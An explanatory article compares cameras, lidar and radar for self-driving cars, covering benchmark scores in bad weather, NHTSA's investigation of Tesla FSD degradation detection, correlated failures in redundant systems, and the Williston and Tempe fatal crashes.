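Researchers often compare the sensors in real weather using K-Radar, a set of South Korean drives recorded with cameras, lidar and imaging radar. Paek and Kong trained one network on all three sensors and tested it with some of them removed. The scores below are for detecting cars, out of 100. A detection counts if the predicted 3D box and the true one share at least 30% of the total volume they cover.

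| Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Radar | 40.7 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Camera and radar | 49.1 | 84.6 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 78.3 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| All three | 78.8 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 65.8 |

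Lidar scored higher in fog than in normal weather, but the fog can't have caused the improvement. The foggy drives took place on different roads with different traffic, and the fog was probably not very thick. Comparing sensors within one kind of weather is therefore more reliable than comparing one sensor across several kinds.

In normal weather, lidar scores far higher than radar, and adding radar raises lidar's score by less than 5 points. In heavy snow, radar scores slightly higher than lidar, and the two together score about 9 points more than radar alone. Snow seems to make the two sensors miss different cars.

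The camera's score of 14.9 is a poor measure of what cameras can do. Paek and Kong used one front camera, shrank its pictures to 704 × 256 pixels, and trained the camera part of the network only on drives in normal or overcast weather. The scoring also requires accurate distances. An otherwise perfect predicted box for a car 4.5 m long counts as correct only if it is at most 2.4 m too near or too far. A camera system that detects a car 50 m away but places it at 55 m gets no credit, and its box counts as a false alarm.

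Park and colleagues tested other networks on K-Radar with a different measure, which compares the boxes seen from above and requires a 50% overlap. Adding lidar to a camera and radar detector raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4 over all weather, but only from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. Adding a camera to a good lidar and radar detector raised the score from 77.5 to 82.0, once the network had learned to ignore the obscured parts of the picture. The camera therefore supplied information that the other two sensors lacked, even though it performed so badly alone.

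An extra sensor doesn't always help. *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) combined radar with camera images in several densities of fog. In light fog, the radar didn't improve the results and added some false alarms, because its coarse picture blurred a picture that was already accurate. In very dense fog, it generally helped.

The BEVFusion paper compares detectors by day and at night on the public nuScenes drives. An early camera-only detector scored 33.7 by day and 13.5 at night, a lidar-only detector scored 62.8 and 35.4, and BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, scored 68.5 and 42.8. Lidar doesn't need daylight, so much of its drop must come from other differences between the day and night drives. The camera detector still lost a larger share of its score. It scored 54% as high as the lidar detector by day and 38% as high at night.

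All these results may overstate how well the detectors work in bad weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many researchers train and test their detectors on the same kinds of weather. A car on the road will sometimes meet conditions that its training data didn't include.

### How far cameras trail on a standard benchmark

On nuScenes, the best camera-only detectors are closer to the combined ones than the K-Radar scores suggest. Among camera-only detectors, StreamPETR (2023) scored 67.6 out of 100 and Sparse4D v3 (2023) scored 71.9, though Sparse4D v3 did so partly by using later frames, which a moving car doesn't have. Narayanan and colleagues' camera and lidar detector scored 74.8 in 2026. The gap is about 3 to 7 points, and newer camera-only detectors may have narrowed it.

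The sensors explain only part of any such difference. *RLG-TPV* (2026) lists a score of 57.2 for CRT-Fusion, which combines cameras with radar but uses small images and a small image network. That is about 10 points below StreamPETR, which does not use radar.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out how nuScenes calculates the score:

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) for five kinds of error) / 10

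mAP measures how many objects the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five errors are in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked, and any error above 1 counts as 1. CRT-Fusion's boxes are on average 0.5 m from the true position, which lowers its overall score by 5 points out of 100. Position errors can also lower mAP, because nuScenes averages it over four limits on how far a box may be from the object: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

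A distance error of half a metre may make no difference to the driving. A car travelling at 15 m/s must brake at 2.81 m/s² to stop just short of a van 40 m ahead, or at 2.85 m/s² if the van is really 39.5 m away. A sideways error of half a metre matters much more, especially near a cyclist, but camera errors are mostly in distance.

Some benchmarks allow for cameras' errors in estimating distance. *CAM3DNet* (2026) uses a standard measure for camera-only detectors on Waymo's public data that tolerates some error along the line of sight. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared camera, lidar and combined detectors on nuScenes and found that the usual error measures penalize cameras much more heavily than a measure designed around safety does. Some of the apparent gains from better detectors also shrank when the score emphasized objects that matter for safety.

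Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how perception errors affect driving. They ran 18,356 simulations of a self-driving car crossing a street with five other vehicles, and altered the information that reached the car's control software in about half of them.

| Error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
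| Missing one vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Missing everything in one region | 4.9 times |
| Directions wrong by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| Reporting a vehicle that isn't there | 2.2 times |
| Information 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Missing a vehicle was clearly worse than misjudging its distance. But the result for distance is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.7 times, and distance errors brought the car significantly closer to other vehicles. The simulation also covers only one junction and a simple controller, so distance could matter more in other situations, such as merging onto a motorway.

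The nuScenes rules also affect the comparison between sensors. The benchmark leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar points, which removes some objects that only a camera could have detected. But it also ignores vehicles beyond 50 m and pedestrians beyond 40 m, where a camera's distance errors are largest. A nuScenes score is therefore little help in judging whether a car can drive safely on a motorway.

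An average score can also hide the most dangerous failures. A detector loses as many points for missing a parked car behind a fence as for missing a car stopped in the lane ahead. Two detectors 5 points apart could therefore be equally safe, or the one with the higher score could be more dangerous.

### The painted wall

The best-known public test of cameras against lidar is a 2025 YouTube video, *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?*, by the American engineer Mark Rober. Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road behind it, and the car crashed through at about 40 mph. The Tesla also hit a child-sized dummy in thick artificial fog and another behind a heavy spray of water. A Lexus fitted with a lidar made by Luminar stopped in all three tests.

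Critics objected that Rober used Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, rather than Full Self-Driving, and that the footage seemed to show Autopilot switching off just before the Tesla reached the wall. They also pointed out that Luminar, which supplied the lidar car, had an obvious interest in the result, that hardly any driver will ever meet a painted wall, and that the video showed too few runs to estimate how often either car would fail.

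Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with Tesla's older computer and cameras didn't stop for the wall, so he had to brake. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software did stop.

The Cybertruck's success makes sense, because its cameras record evidence of the wall. When a car is 40 m from a painted wall and approaching at 18 m/s, everything in the painting grows at the same rate, by 45% a second. On a real road, distant trees and hills hardly grow at all. A network can learn to use that difference, whereas a lidar directly measures 40 m to every point on the wall. The wall is therefore mainly a test of software, which Tesla can improve. The fog test is closer to a test of the sensor, since thick enough fog leaves a camera almost nothing to record. That test also made lidar look better than it is, because lidar fails in thick fog too.

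### Where two sensors fail together

Lidar compensates well for cameras at night, but heavy fog may make both unusable and leave a car with only its radar. The radar can detect a truck ahead, but it can't read a traffic light or reliably pick out a pedestrian among parked cars. The car still has to slow down or stop, but radar gives it a better chance of doing so without hitting anything.

In the table below, the ratings for rain, fog and night come from Wei and colleagues, and the others follow from the physics and tests above. All the ratings assume current sensors in good working order, and a particular model may do better or worse.

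| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Poor | Fair | Good | – |
| Night | Fair | Good | Good | – |
| Heavy rain | Poor | Fair | Good | – |
| Heavy fog, thick dust or smoke | Poor | Poor | Good | Camera and lidar |
| Heavy snow or dense spray | Poor | Poor | Good | Camera and lidar |
| Mud or ice over every sensor | Poor | Poor | Fair to poor | Camera and lidar, sometimes all three |
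| Clean glass wall | Poor | Poor | Fair | Camera and lidar |
| Black, dull object by day | Good | Fair | Good | – |
| Object of unfamiliar shape or size | Fair | Good | Fair | – |
| Stopped vehicle under a bridge | Good | Good | Poor (older) to fair (imaging) | – |
| Pedestrian beside a parked truck | Good | Good | Poor | – |
| Colour of a traffic light | Good | None | None | Lidar and radar |

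## Whether a camera-only car knows when it cannot see

A car that has lost part of its view can still drive safely if its software detects the loss and slows down. Suppose fog prevents a car's cameras from detecting a stopped vehicle more than 50 m away. The car can stop in that distance from 20 m/s if it brakes at 4 m/s², so software that has measured the limit can keep the car to that speed. If the software does not detect the loss and continues at 30 m/s, the car will start to brake 50 m away and hit the vehicle at about 22 m/s, or 50 mph.

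An undetected loss also causes the car to underestimate the risk on a road that appears empty. In the earlier example, one stretch of road in 100 contains a stopped vehicle, and the camera's detector finds 95% of them. When it finds nothing, the chance that a stopped vehicle is there is about 0.05%. If glare cuts the share it finds to 20%, that chance rises to about 0.8%, sixteen times as high. The detector's output is the same in both cases, so the planner can allow for the extra risk only if it also receives a warning about the glare.

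Engineers call the software that gives this warning "degradation detection". Tesla introduced its version in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. A US federal investigation into whether Tesla's version works is now in its third year.

### Judging a camera by its own images

A car with radar or lidar can check its cameras against those sensors, but a camera-only car has to determine from the images alone whether they are good enough. Overlapping cameras help when one lens is dirty, but a low sun can dazzle every forward camera and fog affects all eight cameras, so both can cause common-cause failures.

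The images often contain plenty of evidence. Glare leaves white patches, and dirt leaves a blur that stays in place while the scene moves. Fog reduces contrast in a predictable way, so software could estimate visibility from lane paint. If paint 50 m ahead has 41% as much contrast as the same paint 20 m ahead, the formula in the previous section gives

e^(−3 × 30/V) = 0.41

and the visibility V is about 100 m. Human drivers judge fog by much the same signs.

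This works less well when the software has no information about what should be visible. A smooth, pale area in the distance might be empty road or a cloud of dust hiding a truck. Haze can also hide a dark car while leaving bright lane markings easy to detect, so the image as a whole seems usable.

A developer can train a network to recognize such cases, but needs correctly labeled examples. The network that Park and colleagues trained using lidar and radar needs only camera images once it is running, so a vision-only car could use one like it. Later video might also provide the labels. If the car first detects a truck at 30 m and nothing had been blocking the view, software can mark the earlier frames as degraded.

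### Choosing when to warn

Most public information about Tesla's own detector comes from questions the regulator, NHTSA, has asked the company. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asks for their training data, their counts of right and wrong classifications, and the cut-off that triggers each one. Both therefore appear to be classifiers that learned from labelled examples and act when a score passes a threshold.

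Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute out of every 1,000, or 600 minutes in 10,000 hours of driving. A detector with a low threshold might catch 540 of them and give a false alarm in 1% of the clear minutes, or about 6,000 times. Only 8% of its alerts would be real, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. With a higher threshold, it might give only 300 false alarms, and more than half of its alerts would be real, but it might catch only 360 of the 600 bad minutes.

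NHTSA has asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That suggests Tesla might have room for a more sensitive detector, although one that slowed the car too often could create its own hazard.

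### What the car can do after a warning

A car can clear some visibility problems by itself. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) lists wipers for ordinary rain, headlights for darkness and a change of exposure for bright light. If these don't work, the software can keep driving, slow down, alert the driver or hand over control.

A driver needs time to take over from the car. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped truck, and its software detects poor visibility when the truck is 150 m away. Braking at 4 m/s² takes about 112 m, which leaves the driver 1.25 seconds to notice the alert, find the truck and brake. Braking twice as hard leaves about 3 seconds. If the car instead starts to slow as soon as it detects the problem, the driver has longer to react.

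In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Without a chime, the alert helps only a driver who is looking at the screen, though the change may make sense if most of the earlier alerts were unnecessary.

A human driver is also an imperfect backup for a camera, because fog and low sun affect eyes as well. Most drivers would notice the fog and slow down. The danger is that a driver assumes the car can cope with it. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that drivers may not realize that they are responsible for deciding whether conditions are suitable for the system.

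Tesla's public statements may add to the confusion. In the July letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples of Tesla's publicity, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and the company's "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In its owner's manuals, however, Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, pointed this out to Tesla in an email about a feature that she feared would encourage drowsy people to use the system.

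### From four crashes to nine

In November 2023 a 2021 Tesla Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, according to CBS News. Full Self-Driving (FSD) was engaged. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, to assess whether Tesla's FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One was the Rimrock crash, and another injured someone.

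On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* notes that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The number of crashes had risen to nine, while the number of deaths remained at one. NHTSA lists two incidents with injuries but only one injured person in its table, and does not explain the difference.

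The alleged defect is now only the software's failure to detect its degraded state and "to warn the driver appropriately". By that definition, cameras that can't see through fog are not in themselves defective.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first phase of the investigation. It reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

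Tesla reviewed the nine crashes itself and concluded that its update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. This is weak support for the update, because an earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it, and by Tesla's own account the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the summary that opened the second phase, NHTSA (2026) extended its concern to the updated system and added six more recent incidents for analysis.

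### Direct photon counting

Tesla has also tried to make its cameras less vulnerable to glare. It said on an April 2025 earnings call it had made a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which NHTSA summarizes as eliminating the degradation that glare causes.

Tesla does not appear to have published a technical description. The name suggests that its network receives each pixel's raw reading, which is roughly proportional to the number of photons collected, instead of an image processed for human viewing. That processing can discard useful detail.

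In the earlier example, haze makes a dark car look only about 5% darker than the road behind it. On a scale from 0 to 4,095, the road might read 3,880 and the car 3,700. If the processor turns everything above 3,500 white, the car disappears from the picture, but the raw readings still differ by 180. A network that receives those readings can learn to detect the car.

Raw readings can't distinguish a car from the road once the pixels showing both are saturated, because they all read 4,095. They also help little in thick fog or dust. If visibility is 20 m, an object 50 m away keeps about 0.06% of its contrast, and slight unevenness in the dust would hide it. Using raw readings could plausibly reduce the trouble with glare, but "eliminates" is a much stronger claim, and Tesla has published no tests that support it.

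NHTSA has asked Tesla for those tests and for a list of the cars and software versions that use photon counting. It also wants Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection, and to say whether it adjusted its warning thresholds because of the technique. A network that works better in glare needs fewer glare warnings, but if Tesla cut the warnings by more than the improvement justified, more failures would go undetected.

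### "Radar Saves Us" and the other requests

One of the 24 requests in the July letter concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the first phase. NHTSA writes that it "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The agency wants the related emails, meeting notes, safety assessments and test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

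The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* acknowledges this but still predicts, from the document's title, that it contains an analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss. The title does not justify that prediction.

The answers to some of NHTSA's other requests could be more informative. The agency has asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Anyone with those figures could compare them with the car's stopping distance at each speed. NHTSA has also asked for any poor-visibility tests that Tesla ran before or after it switched to cameras alone.

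Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not seem to have published any answers, ordered a recall or closed the case. Some of the answers may never become public, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential.

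### What nine crashes can show

The nine crashes are good evidence that the failure has happened more than once on real roads, in conditions that NHTSA calls common. They are hard to reconcile with Musk's statement about "all conditions".

The nine recorded crashes aren't enough to work out how often Teslas crash on FSD in poor visibility, because nobody has published how far they drive on it in those conditions. Suppose the cars covered 5 billion miles on FSD over the period. If 1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, there was one crash every 5.6 million miles in those conditions. If the share was 0.1%, there was one every 560,000. Even with the exact mileage, the rate would be uncertain, since nine crashes are consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but won't separate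 foggy miles from clear ones. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions.

The true number of crashes is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) questions Tesla about many crashes, including one of the nine, that the company reported several months or more after they happened. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a 2026 letter that a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so that the company's automated system receives nothing.

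Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from individual crash reports. Poor visibility may not have contributed to the three crashes they identified, but a reader of a redacted report may be unable to tell whether it did.

NHTSA also selected these cases because something had gone wrong. When the software detects fog in time and the driver takes over, there is no crash to report. It is therefore impossible to tell from nine failures what share of dangerous conditions the detector catches, which is why the agency's request for counts of correct and missed detections is important.

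Finally, a human was supposed to be watching the road in every one of these cars. Each crash required both the system and the driver to fail, so the cameras and their software were not the only cause. But drivers must have prevented other crashes that the system would have caused. Nine crashes imply about 900 dangerous failures if drivers catch 99 out of 100, or 45 if they catch only 80 out of 100. In a car with no driver, any such failure would end in a crash unless the car slowed or stopped by itself.

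## Whether more sensors mean fewer failures

When there is no driver to watch the road, a second kind of sensor might catch hazards the cameras miss. How much it helps depends on how often both sensors miss the same hazard. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one hazard in a million. But dense fog or a software error can make both fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 5% of each system's misses have a shared cause, both miss about one hazard in 20,000. That is about 50 times as many as if the misses were independent, but still about one-twentieth as many as either system would miss alone.

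This calculation leaves out false alarms and assumes that the car brakes whenever either system detects something. Elon Musk objects that the two systems will disagree, which he calls "sensor contention", and that the disagreement will do more harm than the extra sensor does good.

### How shared causes limit redundancy

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the formula behind these figures. If two systems each fail with a small probability p, then

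p(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two systems that each miss one hazard in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both miss | Improvement over one system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
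| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 times |
| 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |

Multiplying the two miss rates is roughly right only if the correlation is no larger than the miss rate. If the correlation is larger, improving both systems also helps less than it would if their misses were independent. For example, if both improve tenfold, to one miss in 10,000, and the correlation stays at 0.05, their joint miss rate falls tenfold, to one hazard in 200,000, rather than a hundredfold.

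Misses can be correlated even if the two sensors share no parts or software. Suppose 1% of hazards appear in dense fog, where the camera and the lidar each miss 5% of them, and the rest appear in clear air, where each sensor misses 0.05%. Overall, each sensor misses about one hazard in 1,000. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss about one hazard in 40,000, and 99% of those joint misses happen in fog.

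Keeping this car off the road in dense fog would therefore reduce its joint misses by 99%, to about one in 4 million. The same restriction would only halve the misses of a car with just one of the two sensors, so restricting the operating domain helps more when a car has both.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions that would vote. For example, the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

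In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a missile-defence program, which had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

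They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this would have happened on only about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

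Many of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not quite true once a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Neither error came from the specification. Students working separately probably made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

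Knight and Leveson tested versions of one small program. Their result showed only that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, and they did not conclude that writing several versions is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more of those programs failed on the same test 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The researchers also had every possible group of three vote. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times, so voting removed about two-thirds of the failures. With independent failures, the group average would have been less than one. Of the 17,296 groups,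 11,844 never failed.

A camera and a lidar should share fewer errors than these programs did, because the programs all received the same input and the sensors receive different signals. But the same engineers usually decide which objects both systems should detect, and they may train both on the same labelled drives. If those drives contain no overturned trucks, neither system has learned to recognize one, although the lidar still gets echoes from it.

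### How often perception errors coincide

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of simple neural networks to recognize handwritten letters or classify small photographs, then measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. When both networks received the same images, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74. Training them on separate sets of examples lowered it somewhat, but giving them different designs made almost no difference.

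The networks' errors also coincided almost perfectly on the images they were most confident about. This is a problem for a system that relies on low confidence to warn of a mistake.

In another test, five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors. The average correlation between their errors fell to about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

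Different inputs helped a lot but did not make the networks' errors independent. But these were toy problems, and each network misread roughly a quarter of the digits. If a real camera and a real lidar each miss one hazard in 1,000, the correlation between their errors could be much higher or much lower.

Studies with real sensors suggest that cameras and lidar often miss different objects. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance hindered pedestrian detection more for camera systems than for lidar systems, while lidar systems depended more on attributes of the pedestrian, such as speed. In *VaLID* (2024), the lidar detectors scored higher overall but produced many false alarms, and the camera detectors found some objects that a lidar detector had missed.

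In one scene from *FOMO-3D* (2026), a lidar detector missed an adult and a construction worker and reported a bicycle that wasn't there. Adding a camera corrected all three errors. In another scene, however, the camera stage produced duplicate detections of construction workers, and the system failed to remove some of them.

Researchers can look for shared causes more directly by disturbing one sensor or both and comparing the results. Narayanan and colleagues list scores for several detectors on nuScenes drives with artificial faults. The percentages below show how much of its normal mean average precision (mAP) each detector kept. The camera detector is BEVFormer, the lidar detector is CenterPoint, and BEVFusion combines both sensors.

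| Artificial fault | Camera | Lidar | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the images | 36% | Unaffected | 94% |
| Motion blur in the images | 48% | Unaffected | 95% |
| Fog | 79% | 74% | 79% |
| Part of the lidar's view lost | Unaffected | 35% | 40% |

When only the images were noisy or blurred, the combined detector's score barely fell. Fog disturbed both sensors, and the combined detector lost about as large a share of its score as the lidar-only and camera-only detectors did. It still scored highest in fog, at 54 out of 100, compared with 44 for lidar and 33 for cameras. Narayanan and colleagues' own detector kept 89% of its score in fog, so better software can make up for some of the damage when one cause disturbs both sensors.

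Researchers have done few tests with faults in several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier studies had barely covered such combinations.

It is also hard to prove that a correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that this takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, so a developer that validates its two channels separately to save test driving, as Mobileye hopes to, may not save any. The developer can instead argue from physics, for example that sun glare has no effect on radio waves. This argument is good but covers only the causes someone has thought of.

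### Choosing when to brake

Adding a sensor can reduce missed hazards, false alarms or both, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose a car drives a million stretches of road, 1,000 of which contain a hazard. The camera system misses 2% of hazards and gives a false alarm on one empty stretch in 10,000. Lidar and radar each miss 5% and give a false alarm on one in 2,000. If all their errors are independent, the results are:

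| When the car brakes | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects something | 20 | 100 |
| Lidar detects something | 50 | 500 |
| Camera or lidar detects something | 1 | 600 |
| Camera and lidar both detect it | 69 | Fewer than 1 |
| Any two of the three sensors detect it | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

With only a camera and a lidar, the developer has to trade missed hazards against false alarms. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses almost nothing but brakes needlessly six times as often as it would with the camera alone. If it brakes only when both do, it almost never brakes needlessly, but adding lidar has made it less safe, because it misses more than three times as many hazards as it would with the camera alone.

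A third sensor removes most of this trade-off. If the car responds whenever any two of the three sensors report a hazard, it misses fewer hazards and has fewer false alarms than with the camera alone, even though lidar and radar are both worse than the camera in this example. The benefit would be smaller if the sensors sometimes failed for the same reason. For instance, if one hazard in 1,000 were invisible to all three, the car would miss about five hazards instead of four.

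The best rule also depends on how dangerous a needless stop is. If every missed hazard and one false alarm in 1,000 lead to a crash, the car crashes about 20 times with the camera alone, four times with the two-out-of-three rule, and fewer than two times if it brakes whenever the camera or lidar detects something. If one false alarm in 100 leads to a crash instead, braking when either sensor detects something results in seven crashes, and the two-out-of-three rule becomes the best.

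### Phantom braking

Needless braking, which drivers call "phantom braking", can cause a crash if the car behind is too close. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars will collide, because they needed to be at least 45 m apart.

Brief braking is much less dangerous. If the car in front brakes for one second and then holds its speed at 24 m/s, the gap shrinks only to about 21 m. So when one sensor detects an obstacle and another doesn't, the car can start to brake while the software checks a few more frames, then release the brakes if there is no obstacle.

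Checking for too long is also dangerous. In the street crossings simulated by Nascimento and colleagues, delaying information to the control software by 20 simulation cycles did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but a delay of 40 cycles tripled them.

Missed vehicles were more dangerous than phantom ones in those simulations, but developers may hear more about false alarms. *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that test drivers easily notice false alarms because the car stops or swerves for phantom objects. If the software misses a real object and the driver brakes in time, the miss may go unnoticed. A company that responds mainly to complaints could therefore end up with software that brakes too rarely.

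Phantom braking also happens without any disagreement between sensors, because a camera system can raise false alarms by itself. The US regulator's 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking began with Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, many of which Tesla had built without radar.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. The Model S had a forward camera and a forward radar, but neither Autopilot nor the separate emergency braking system slowed the car.

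Tesla said at the time that Autopilot had not detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Musk added that the radar filtered out anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid unnecessary braking.

The regulator, NHTSA, gave a different explanation when it closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. The emergency braking was designed to prevent rear-end collisions. The camera software had not been trained to recognize the side of a trailer, and the radar system looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, likewise found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

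If NHTSA's explanation is right, Williston was a common-cause failure. The camera and radar measure different things, but both systems had the same gap because their designers had planned for the same kind of crash. Several students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made a similar mistake when they overlooked the same geometric case. The designers could not have estimated the risk of a crash like Williston by multiplying the camera's miss rate by the radar's.

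The crash had causes other than the sensors. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for not paying attention, which it said Autopilot's design had allowed for long periods.

In September 2016, Tesla announced that radar could now trigger braking without confirmation from the camera, a move from requiring both sensors towards accepting either. To limit false alarms, Tesla planned to record where its cars had safely driven past signs and bridges that produced strong radar echoes, so that later cars would not brake for them. But in March 2019, a Model 3 with a camera and radar still drove under another crossing trailer while on Autopilot in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver.

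### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had lidar, radar and cameras, and Uber's software was driving. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The NTSB found that the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 43 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching between categories several times. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

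Each time the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. When it classified her as an unknown object, it treated her as stationary. As a result, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path, even though it had several seconds of good measurements of her walking across the road.

The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited for a second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s² instead of waiting, it would have reached her at about 15 mph, ignoring the short time brakes take to build pressure.

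The crash is poor evidence that a car needs more sensors, because this one already had three kinds and they had detected the pedestrian. It is also poor evidence for a camera-only design, because the faults were in classification, prediction and the rule for braking, and a camera-only car could have the same ones. One way to avoid depending on an object's category is to mark space as filled without identifying what fills it, as Tesla's occupancy network does. This approach also works with lidar.

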